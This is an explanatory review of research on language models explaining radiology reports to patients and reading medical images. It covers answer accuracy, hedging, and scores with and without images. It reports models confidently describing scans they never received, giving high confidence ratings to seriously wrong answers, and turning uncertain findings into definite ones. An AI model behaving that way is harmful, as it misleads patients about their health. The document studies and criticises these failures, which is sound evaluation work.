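Besides a simpler version of the whole report, patients usually want to know what a word means, how serious a finding is or what happens next. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately models answer such questions.

One study used 200 reports from a Boston hospital, covering CT, MRI, ultrasound, X-rays and mammograms. To find out what patients ask, the researchers sorted the questions in 200 posts from a Reddit medical forum into ten types. GPT-4o then wrote one question of each type for each report, for a total of 2,000 questions.

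Three models answered the questions: GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Each model answered every question twice, once from the report alone and once with details about the patient, for a total of 12,000 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each answer as accurate and complete, as ambiguous or incomplete, or as seriously wrong. The table shows the share of accurate and complete answers for seven of the ten types.

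| What the question was about | Grok 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Location in the body | 98.2% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Next steps | 95.8% | 96.5% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| Significance and prognosis | 93.0% | 94.8% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| Overview of the report | 95.2% | 88.5% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Details of a finding | 91.5% | 89.2% | 68.5% | 83.1% |
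| Certainty of the diagnosis | 92.0% | 92.5% | 62.3% | 82.3% |

GPT-4o mini accounts for most of the difference between 98.1% for terms and 82.3% for diagnostic certainty. The other two models scored only 6 or 7 points lower on diagnostic certainty than on terms. GPT-4o mini's main problem was leaving out something important, which it did in 30% of its answers about certainty, compared with 1% or less for the other models.

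Some of the harder types of question were less common on the forum. About three quarters of the questions were about significance, next steps, the meaning of terms or an overview of the report. Of these four types, only overview questions scored below 90% on average.

The models probably did better on the test than they would with patients' own prompts, because the test prompt told them to identify the relevant parts of the report and explain their reasoning before answering. Few patients would think to request this. The questions were also tidier than real ones, and patients could not ask follow-up questions.

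### Confidence and serious errors

The models also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Gemini marked 131 answers as seriously wrong, 108 of them from GPT-4o mini, and most of the 131 had a confidence rating of at least 8. Shin and colleagues report ratings that high for 62% of Claude's seriously wrong answers, 94% of GPT-4o mini's and 100% of Grok's. The counts behind these percentages add up to 146 instead of 131, so the exact shares are uncertain.

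The models gave high ratings to both their right and wrong answers. GPT-4o mini rated 84% of its answers 9 out of 10, Claude rated 71% of its answers 9, and Grok rated 69% of its answers 10. Among answers rated 8 or higher, 16% of GPT-4o mini's, 6% of Claude's and 5% of Grok's were inadequate, about the same as among all their answers. A patient who saw a 9 would therefore learn almost nothing about whether that answer was right. These ratings concern written reports, not images.

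The number of serious errors is doubtful because a model, Gemini, marked the answers. Radiologists checked a random sample of 1,200 answers. Gemini had marked 17 as seriously wrong, but the radiologists confirmed only 3 and judged 11 to be fully accurate. They also found 2 serious errors in answers that Gemini had passed. Five serious errors in 1,200 answers would mean about 50 in all 12,000, though five is too few for a precise estimate. The radiologists considered 97% of the sample accurate and complete, compared with Gemini's 90%, so the accuracy figures in the table are probably too low.

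Radiologists can also miss errors in a fluent answer. One report described four broken ribs and a dislocated hip, but GPT-4o mini wrote in its summary that there were "no serious fractures". Two of the three radiologists at first gave the summary full marks, but all three gave it the lowest mark after reading Gemini's reasons for failing it.

### Adding the patient's details

In this test, giving the models the patient's age, sex, race and insurance made their answers slightly worse. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.5% for Grok, from 94.5% to 93.2% for Claude and from 84.0% to 83.9% for GPT-4o mini. The drop was not statistically significant for any single model, and the combined effect was only just significant.

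Individual answers changed more than these averages suggest. In 317 of 6,000 pairs, an accurate answer became inadequate when the model had the details. Since the average fell by less than one point, roughly 270 answers must have changed in the other direction. Much of this could be ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt, which the researchers could have estimated by repeating prompts.

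In one case, the question asked where a fractured fourth rib was, although the report did not confirm a fracture. Grok pointed this out when the prompt left out the patient's details. When the prompt included them, Grok accepted the fracture and explained how such injuries heal "especially at age 87". It also mentioned what Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, should cover. The details seem to have made Grok more likely to accept a fracture, but the question had already suggested one.

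The details in this test were mostly irrelevant to the report's contents, unlike symptoms or earlier scan results, which can change the meaning of a finding. The results therefore don't mean that patients should withhold medical information.

### Summaries of altered reports

If a summary omits a detail, it can be hard to tell whether the model ignored it or sensibly left it out. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by changing reports and checking whether the summaries changed with them. The models were only supposed to pass the changes on, not to detect them.

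The researchers altered the impressions of 300 CT and MRI reports in two ways. In one, they replaced one term, up to 4 terms or up to 16 terms with others that changed the meaning, such as "mild" with "severe" or "adenoma" (a benign tumour) with "adenocarcinoma" (a cancer). In the other, they removed the most informative parts of the impression. Six models summarised the original and altered texts for patients, and GPT-5 compared the summaries.

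The models handled removals well. GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected them in 87 to 90% of cases, depending on the prompt. Its summaries fully reflected replaced terms in only about 40% of cases and partly reflected them in another 42 to 43%. The table shows how often the two best-known models, both tested in October 2025, failed to reflect a replaced term.

| Type of term replaced | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
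|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Description, such as severity | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

The summaries omitted disease names least often, perhaps because a summary makes little sense without them. A modifier can disappear without leaving an obvious gap. In one report, the researchers changed "mild" enlargement of lymph nodes near the right lung to "marked" enlargement. Claude's summary mentioned only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", so a patient could not tell whether the enlargement was mild or marked. Changes involving the word "suspicious", which often signals possible cancer, did not appear in the summary in more than half of cases with both models.

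The longer of the two prompts told the models to be reassuring where appropriate and to avoid needlessly alarming language. GPT-5-mini did about equally well with the other prompt, a single sentence without that instruction, so the instruction may not be why the models dropped words such as "marked".

The miss rates may overstate the problem. GPT-5 had to list every change it noticed between the two summaries, and any change it left out counted as a miss by the summarising model. An impression with 16 replacements could also end up as one no radiologist would write.

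Some summaries also added content that the reports did not support. GPT-5 found such additions in 28 to 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries of reports with replaced terms, and in 35 to 36% of Claude's. Two radiologists and GPT-5 then examined 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, and at least two of the three found additions in 66 (63%), a much higher share. The radiologists often disagreed with each other about what counted as an addition.

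Most additions were less alarming than the word "hallucination" suggests. Of the 100 in those 66 summaries, 45 were recommendations for follow-up that the report didn't contain, and only 2 were invented diseases. Unsupported advice can still lead to needless appointments or worry. The Emory radiologists' edits were almost all deletions, which also suggests that models tend to include too much.

### From "cannot be excluded" to a firm statement

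Changes in certainty matter because a single phrase can determine what a patient should do. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) gives the example of a scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The report says that the contrast dye was poorly timed and that "no large central filling defect is seen, but pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded".

On such a scan, the dye makes the arteries bright, and a clot appears as a dark gap, or filling defect. If the scanner takes the images too early or too late, the arteries are less bright and a small clot can be hard to see. The radiologist is therefore fairly confident that there is no large clot in the main arteries but can't be as confident about smaller clots.

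A model could simplify the sentence in three ways:

| Possible explanation | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|
| "You have a blood clot in your lung." | Turns a possibility into a diagnosis |
| "The scan found no blood clot in your lungs." | Suggests that the scan ruled out a clot |
| "The scan showed no large clot, but it wasn't clear enough to rule out a smaller one." | Preserves the uncertainty |

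The first version could frighten a patient who has no clot. The second could be more dangerous, because someone who is still short of breath might decide not to seek help.

Du and colleagues tested how often models make such changes, using 1,200 clinical documents, a third of them sections of radiology reports. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to rewrite the documents for patients. The rewrites kept only 33 to 48% of the conditions the researchers tracked. Of those kept, 43 to 45% became definite statements. Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements reduced this to 34 to 40%.

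These rates probably overstate how often the models removed real doubt, because the researchers also counted plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", which made up 35% of the tracked phrases. An automatic check may also miss a hedge that the model has reworded in everyday language. Models do sometimes convey doubt correctly. When Paschali and colleagues changed "no evidence" of gallbladder inflammation to "cannot exclude", one summary said that inflammation "cannot be ruled out".

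The models may be better at identifying a radiologist's uncertainty than at preserving it in a simplified report. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini short passages and asked it to rate each one's certainty on five defined levels, it chose the right level 78% of the time. Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accurately answered 92% of Shin and colleagues' direct questions about diagnostic certainty. A patient might therefore learn more by asking "How sure is the radiologist?" after reading a simplified report, though neither study tested this.

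## Tests with the image removed

A model can correctly answer a patient's question about a scan without reading the image, because the question itself can suggest the answer. For example, if someone with sudden chest pain uploads an X-ray and asks, "Do I have a collapsed lung?", a model may correctly say yes without using the X-ray.

Researchers can check whether a model relies on the image by asking questions that should need one, then asking them again with the image removed. The second score shows how much the model can infer from the wording, the answer options and its medical knowledge.

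### Why the questions have to be the same

Comparing scores on written questions with scores on image questions is simpler but can mislead. In *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, Huang, Samvelian and colleagues (2026) gave five multimodal models an American College of Radiology examination for residents. The models averaged 91% on the 42 written questions and 55% on the 64 with images. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on both, with 95% and 64%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap, with 93% and 47%. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* also reports higher scores on text questions for all five models it covers, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

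The two sets of questions were different, as in the earlier comparison of text and image questions. For instance, seven of the 42 written questions in the residents' examination were about physics.

Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, avoided this problem with 2,579 image questions from Japan's licensing examinations for 11 health professions. They gave 20 models each question with and without its images, which allows four outcomes:

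| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the image** | The text was enough | The image helped |
| **Wrong with the image** | The image misled the model | Neither was enough |

Images helped the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models on 22 to 28% of questions and misled them on fewer than 6%. The overall change in a model's score can hide these separate effects. One small medical model gained only 0.3 points from images, because they corrected 8.3% of its answers but made another 8.0% wrong.

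Six commercial models averaged 68% on questions about X-rays and other scans without seeing the images, and only 9 points more with them. On the public health nurses' examination, where most images were charts and tables, the images raised their average by 40 points. The text of a scan question usually describes the patient, which narrows down the diagnosis, but chart questions seldom include the chart's numbers in the text.

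### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

A model asked about an image it hasn't received should point out that the image is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Mirage*, using 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common test instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate was 90 to 100% for most models.

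Some of the descriptions would pass for real reports. GPT-5 wrote a report of a normal chest X-ray, with findings and an impression. Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on the left side of the brain. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The invented findings also tended to be diseases. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a non-existent chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each. For all five image types, the model named a disease more often than it gave a normal result or refused, and its common answers included heart attack and melanoma. The prompt contributed to this, because in it the researchers said that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis.

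The models described nonexistent images less often in the companies' consumer apps than through developer interfaces. But the difference disappeared when the researchers added a line stating that the message had an attachment. A patient whose upload fails could therefore get a description of a scan that the model never received, particularly if the app's message to the model still lists an attachment.

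Later work suggests that the problem is common but developers can reduce it. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found that 14 models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence 57–75% of the time. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes extra training that cut the rate from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. The trained models no longer invented findings for blank images. Most of the remaining failures involved a real image of the right kind but from the wrong case, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made models refuse some valid images.

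### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then measured how much inference from text contributes to scores on benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro with and without images on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of the scores they got with images. This share ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

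These percentages don't account for lucky guesses. Only one of the six benchmarks was devoted to radiology, and it consisted of yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 80% on it with images would score about 50% without them by guessing at random, which is 63% of its original score.

Other figures in the same paper suggest that the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, relied less on text. On MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of 2,000 difficult medical questions, it scored 78% with images and 38% without them, so it kept about half its score. GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its score without images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 75%. Gemini 3 Pro's gain of about 40 points from images conflicts with the paper's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them.

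Part of the score without images comes from how multiple-choice questions are written. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models with downloadable weights on six medical benchmarks. The average score was 63% with the full question, 54% without the image and 30% with only the answer options. In 306 questions, the right answer stood out as the longest or most specific option. Editing the options to remove this clue lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

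A model can learn such clues very effectively if it trains on enough questions from one source. *ReXVQA* (2025) introduced a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. It reported that the medical model MedGemma scored 83% and the best radiologist 77%, and presented this as the first time AI had consistently surpassed experts at reading chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the questions with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, this model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored the radiologists by more than 10 points on average.

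This result undermines the claim about surpassing experts, because a model can score highly on ReXVQA without the X-rays. The result doesn't show that MedGemma failed to use them. The small model was also trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test questions, an advantage that a general-purpose model may lack.

### Telling the model to guess

The wording of the prompt also affects scores without images. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions twice without images, once with no comment and once with a note that the image was missing and an instruction to guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On the benchmark that covers 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was lower in 23 and higher in 5.

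The researchers suggest that when a model assumes there is an image, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess. Another possible explanation is that the model reasons less carefully when asked to guess. Either way, tests in which the model is told that the image is missing may underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

To make benchmarks fairer, Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without seeing the image. Doing this for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro's score with images fell from 78% to 52%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 66% to 41%.

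The method also removes many sound questions. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so luck alone could remove almost half of a benchmark. The remaining questions are unusually hard, and some have wording that points to a wrong answer. The lower scores are useful for comparing the three models, as the researchers recommend, but they don't estimate how often a model reads an image correctly.

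### Questions that clinicians say need the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had clinicians, rather than models, choose the questions. The study started with image quizzes from two medical journals, which include skin photographs and pathology slides as well as scans. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, but only from 87% to 83% on the *JAMA* quiz, where the text contains more of the information.

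They then selected 175 questions from the first quiz that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. The text of many was little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 37% |
| o3 | 62% | 38% |

The image made a much larger difference on these questions, but the models still scored well above chance without it. They may have remembered some of the questions, which are online, or noticed which option was the most likely answer in a quiz. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With the image it rose to 91%, because the image makes unrelated options easy to rule out.

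GPT-4o scored 3% without images because it usually refused to answer. Refusals count as failures on this test, but refusing is the best response when a patient's scan didn't upload.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. The researchers conclude that models rely on learned links between images and answers, but the replacement images may simply have been harder to interpret. With 52% correct, GPT-5 still seems to have often followed the new images, since a model that ignored them would have kept choosing the old answers.

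### Swapping and covering chest X-rays

In June 2026, another group used swapped images to audit eight systems with downloadable weights, none of them a leading commercial model. The main test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether one showed a particular abnormality.

Two simple baselines showed that a raw score can mean little. A medical language model that received only the questions scored 55%, higher than two of the multimodal systems. It scored 92% on a group of questions where the abnormality was always present, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The researchers therefore also used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for any system that always gives the same answer.

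Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model from Google, had a balanced accuracy of 63% on the questions that depended on the image, compared with 53% for the text-only model. Gemma clearly used the X-rays, but they gave it only a modest advantage.

The researchers then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. A model that reads the image should change its answer. One medical system answered "yes" to everything, so its answers never changed. Gemma and three other systems that used the image changed about half of the answers they originally got right.

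For 452 X-rays, the researchers also covered the area where a radiologist had marked the abnormality. This changed 30% of Gemma's correct answers, while covering an area of the same size elsewhere changed only 3 to 10%, depending on its position. The marked area therefore affected some of Gemma's answers, but most stayed the same without it.

That last result sounds worse than it is. When two radiologists took a similar test, covering the marked area changed 38% of one's correct answers and only 13% of the other's. An abnormality can extend beyond the marked box or have visible effects elsewhere in the chest. A test on 200 X-rays, half with the abnormality and half without, gives better evidence of a gap between the systems and the radiologists. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50 to 73%.

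### A board examination with and without images

The most encouraging results for image reading come from Japan's board examination in diagnostic radiology. Its questions are available only to members of the Japan Radiological Society, so models are less likely to have memorised them.

*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in spring 2025 on 233 of these questions, with and without images. Images improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount for only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 59% to 70%) and GPT-4.5 (from 59% to 67%). OpenAI's o3 had the highest score with images, 72%, but scored 67% without them.

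Miki and colleagues repeated the test on 327 questions with three models released in November 2025, and kept Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison.

| Model | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.1's gain could be due to chance, but the other three gains were statistically significant. In both Japanese studies, the prompt for the test without images stated that the models would receive only text. If telling models that an image is missing lowers their scores, as it did for GPT-5.1 in *Mirage*, these gains may be slightly too large.

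To test whether the mere presence of an image improved the models' performance, Miki and colleagues gave the models the 94 questions from 2025 with images from other questions.

| Model | Correct image | No image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 81% | 76% |

All three models did worse with the wrong image than with none, so Gemini 3 Pro's improvement must have come from the content of the correct images. The other two models dropped by only four or five questions each. Even with the wrong images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 69% of the questions correctly, which shows that the text contained a lot of information.

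GPT-5.1 gained little from the images, but it rarely ignored them. Two radiologists rated how well each model described the images in the 2025 questions. They gave low ratings to 34 of GPT-5.1's answers and 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's. Only 3 of GPT-5.1's 34 low-rated answers showed no attempt to interpret the image. In most of the others, GPT-5.1 described an abnormality wrongly, invented one or missed one.

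Expectations can also lead to a wrong reading of an image. In one question, scans of a patient's lungs showed similarly reduced air flow and blood flow. All four models described the air flow as normal, which, combined with reduced blood flow, would have suggested a blood clot. Four of the five radiologists in the study also got this question wrong.

Those five radiologists had recently passed the 2025 examination. They averaged 72% on the 94 questions, with scores from 65% to 83%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%. The radiologists reconstructed their answers three months later, so their exact scores are uncertain. More importantly, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% without any images, which was above the radiologists' average with them. Its score of 88% therefore doesn't show that it reads scans better than they do.

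### How much of a score comes from the image

Gemini 3 Pro's score on all 327 questions can be split into three parts. Each question had five options, and about nine in ten questions had only one right answer, so random guessing would score roughly 20%.

| Part of the score | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1 in 5 | 20.0 |
| Wording and medical knowledge | 74.3 − 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Added by the image | 85.3 − 74.3 | 11.0 |
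| Total | | 85.3 |

Of the 65.3 points above chance, 54.3 (83%) did not require the image. That share was 38% for GPT-5 on the 175 questions chosen by clinicians, so it depends heavily on the choice of questions.

An image can't improve the score on a question the model already answers correctly, so the 11-point difference is not a direct measure of how well Gemini 3 Pro reads images. The model missed 84 questions without images and got 36 more right overall with them, which is 43% of the largest possible gain.

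A model can read images well and still lose little accuracy when they are removed. Suppose a model can answer 74% of questions from the text and 60% from the image, and success with one is unrelated to success with the other. It can then answer 1 − (0.26 × 0.40), or about 90%, of the questions from at least one of the two. Removing the images lowers its accuracy by only about 16 percentage points, although it can answer 60% of the questions from the images alone.

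A high score without images doesn't show that a model ignores an image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that it does. But the score with images overstates how well the model reads them. This matters most for a patient who uploads a scan with no medical history, because that patient supplies none of the clues that an examination question contains.

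## Image-reading tests, from obvious to subtle findings

The text of exam questions contains many clues, so a fairer test of image reading uses as little text as possible. Researchers usually show the model a scan, ask whether one finding is present and compare the answer with a radiologist's. Most of the findings are common, unlike those in expert-level puzzle cases. Some studies split the results by how visible the finding is. In this section, "subtle" means small or faint.

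The table gives each model's sensitivity.

| Finding | Easier group | Harder group | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Large: 19–36% | Small: 17–20% | GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet | Tested October–November 2025 |
| Pneumothorax | Largest third: 0% | Smallest third: 0% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Published November 2026 |
| Children's arm and leg fractures | Displaced: 100% | Non-displaced: 84.5% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Published September 2026 |
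| Children's wrist fractures | Displaced: 56% | All fractures, mostly slight: 40% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Tested August–September 2025 |
| Brain haemorrhage, 4–6 slices | Within the brain: 88% | Subdural: 62% | GPT-5.3 | Tested March 2026 |
| Brain haemorrhage, one slice | Within the brain: 100% | Subarachnoid: 15% | GPT-4o | Published April 2026 |

Models usually score lower on the harder group, but the gap ranges from zero to 85 points. The gap is small for pneumothorax because the models also missed most of the large pneumothoraces.

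### Pneumothorax by size

The largest of these tests used 10,675 chest X-rays from a public collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. In *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026), researchers in İzmir told three models to answer 1 if a pneumothorax was present or strongly suspected and 0 if not. They called a pneumothorax small if it covered less than about 1% of the image and large if it covered more than about 3%.

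All three models had a specificity above 90%, but none detected much more than a third of even the large pneumothoraces. Gemini 2 Pro had the highest accuracy, 79%. A program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would have scored 78%, because 78% of the X-rays showed none.

The study also reports 98 to 99% accuracy for large pneumothoraces, even though the models missed most of them. Large ones made up only 2% of the X-rays, so missing them hardly affects accuracy. The calculation also seems to leave out false alarms, since a model that wrongly flags 5% of normal X-rays can't be 98% accurate on a set that is nearly all normal.

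The researchers suggest that such models could help confirm a pneumothorax but not rule one out. Even their value for confirmation is doubtful in ordinary use. If 2% of X-rays showed a pneumothorax, a model with the study's best sensitivity (36%) and best specificity (95%) would be right about only 13% or so of the X-rays it flagged.

The models could answer with only one character, so they couldn't describe the image or express doubt, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers cite an earlier test of ChatGPT on 200 patients that found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 89%, so the images and the prompt probably affect the results a great deal.

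In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five models on 864 X-rays from the same collection, half of them with a pneumothorax. All five models have downloadable weights, and four were trained for medicine. The general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces, and neither did two of the medical models. MedGemma's sensitivity rose from 40% for the smallest third of pneumothoraces to 55% for the largest third. Lingshu, a medical version of Qwen, detected 86% overall, with no clear trend by size, but it also flagged 25% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax.

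Qwen's wrong answers looked competent. On an X-ray from another collection, it explained that a pneumothorax would appear as a clear space between the lung and the chest wall, then wrongly stated that there was none. A patient could easily mistake this for a careful reading.

An average over several findings can hide a failure of this kind. MedGemma had the best average accuracy (70%) on a set of questions about seven findings, yet it detected only 38% of the pneumothoraces. It detected 95% of cases of atelectasis (partial lung collapse), but mainly because it reported atelectasis so often, including on 68% of the X-rays without it.

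### The same model on children's fractures

Two studies of children's fractures tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and reached very different results. For *Benchmarking Gemini 1.5 Pro in Pediatric Emergency Radiology* (2026), Benelli, Labianca and colleagues in Rome displayed 182 children's X-rays on a hospital monitor, photographed the screen with a phone and gave the photographs to the model. It detected all 41 displaced fractures, in which the pieces of bone have moved out of line, and 60 of the 71 non-displaced ones.

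It also reported a fracture in 9 of the 70 children without one, each time mistaking a growth plate for a break. A growth plate, the band of cartilage where a child's bone lengthens, appears on an X-ray as a dark line across the bone, as a fracture can.

Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, tested three models on wrist X-rays of 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. Buckle fractures, in which the bone's surface bulges but doesn't break through, made up 79% of the fractures. For comparison, the researchers trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), a conventional image-analysis program, on X-rays of other children from the same hospital.

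| | Sensitivity, all fractures | Specificity | Sensitivity, displaced fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 14% | About 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 70% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 69% | 56% |
| Trained CNN | 75% | 89% | 96% |

GPT-4o and Claude did no better than guessing. GPT-4o detected 85% of the fractures but also flagged 86% of the children without one, while Claude reported a fracture in about 30% of children, whether or not they had one. Gemini was only slightly better than chance.

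The CNN detected 96% of displaced fractures and 72% of buckle fractures, a pattern one would expect if it based its answers on the bone in the image. People also find buckle fractures harder to detect. The review *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Wrist Joint Injury Diagnosis* describes a study in which radiology residents were 80% accurate on children's wrist fractures of any kind and 69% accurate on buckle fractures. With help from a trained program, their accuracy rose to 93% and 92%, respectively.

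### How the mix of cases changes the score

A model's overall sensitivity depends on how many of the cases in the test are obvious:

overall sensitivity = (share obvious × sensitivity on obvious cases) + (share subtle × sensitivity on subtle cases)

The next table applies this formula to Gemini's results in Rome and the CNN's results in the wrist study. Displaced fractures count as obvious and the others as subtle, and only the proportion of each changes.

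| Share of fractures that are displaced | Gemini 1.5 Pro (100% and 84.5%) | Trained CNN (96% and 72%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.5% | 93% |
| 37%, as in Rome | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 86% | 74% |

The CNN's score varies by 19 points, even though neither program's ability to read X-rays changes. Gemini's score varies by only 12 points, but its missed fractures rise from 1.5 in every 100 on a test set rich in obvious fractures to 14 in every 100 on one made up mostly of subtle fractures. The first test set would therefore make Gemini look about nine times as safe. Haupt and colleagues cite *Impact of test set composition on AI performance* (Till, Scherkl and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that the choice of cases can substantially change the measured performance of wrist-fracture programs.

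The larger share of subtle fractures in the wrist study seems to explain very little of the gap between the two Gemini results, although Benelli and colleagues attribute part of the gap to it. If 79% of the fractures in Rome had been subtle, Gemini's sensitivity there would still have been (21% × 100%) + (79% × 84.5%), or about 88%. In the wrist study it was 40%, and Gemini also missed almost half of the displaced fractures.

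Something else must account for most of the difference. Benelli and colleagues point out that the person taking the photograph had already cropped and centred the injured area, which showed the model where to look. They also left out X-rays that were unclear or of poor quality. The children in their study were about two years older on average, and the injuries were in various bones of the arms and legs. Benelli and colleagues also cite Haupt and colleagues' request that the models draw boxes around fractures, but this can't directly explain the low scores, which come from a separate yes-or-no answer.

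### Newer models and the missing normal wrists

Newer models score much higher on wrist fractures, but the evidence has a serious gap. In March 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (*AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*) gave five models X-rays of 50 fractures of the distal radius, the wrist end of a forearm bone. They asked each model five times per case whether there was a fracture, whether it extended into the joint and whether it was displaced.

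| | Fracture detected | Joint involvement, accuracy | Displacement, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 54.8% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.2% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 72.0% | 55.6% | 65.2% |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 46.0% | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 39.6% | 53.6% | 34.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 100% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

All 50 wrists were broken, so a model that reported a fracture in every X-ray would have scored 100%. The test can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognises fractures or reports them too readily. The lower scores of ChatGPT, ERNIE and Grok are more informative, because they show these models missed many fractures in images from a public teaching site.

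None of the models could tell whether the fracture extended into the joint. All five did worse on this question than a program that always gave the more common answer. Only three beat that program at judging displacement, by 3 to 8 points. Both features help doctors choose between a cast and an operation.

Asking again doesn't necessarily expose the error. Claude's answers about the joint were very consistent across the five attempts, although only 52% were right.

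### Bone tumours: detection and malignancy

A test that included normal X-rays shows how misleading high sensitivity can be. *Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026) covers 3,646 bone X-rays, half of them with a tumour or similar lesion. Between December 2025 and March 2026, researchers gave five models each X-ray with the patient's age and sex, and asked whether there was a lesion and, if so, whether it was benign or malignant. These are the results for the three best-known models.

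| | Lesions detected | Normal X-rays correctly called normal | Malignant lesions labelled malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 69% | 92% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 20% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 85% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a lesion in nearly every X-ray, normal or not. If the study hadn't included normal X-rays, its 99% score would have looked like the best result in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 may behave differently, but their high fracture scores also need to be checked against their results on normal wrist X-rays.

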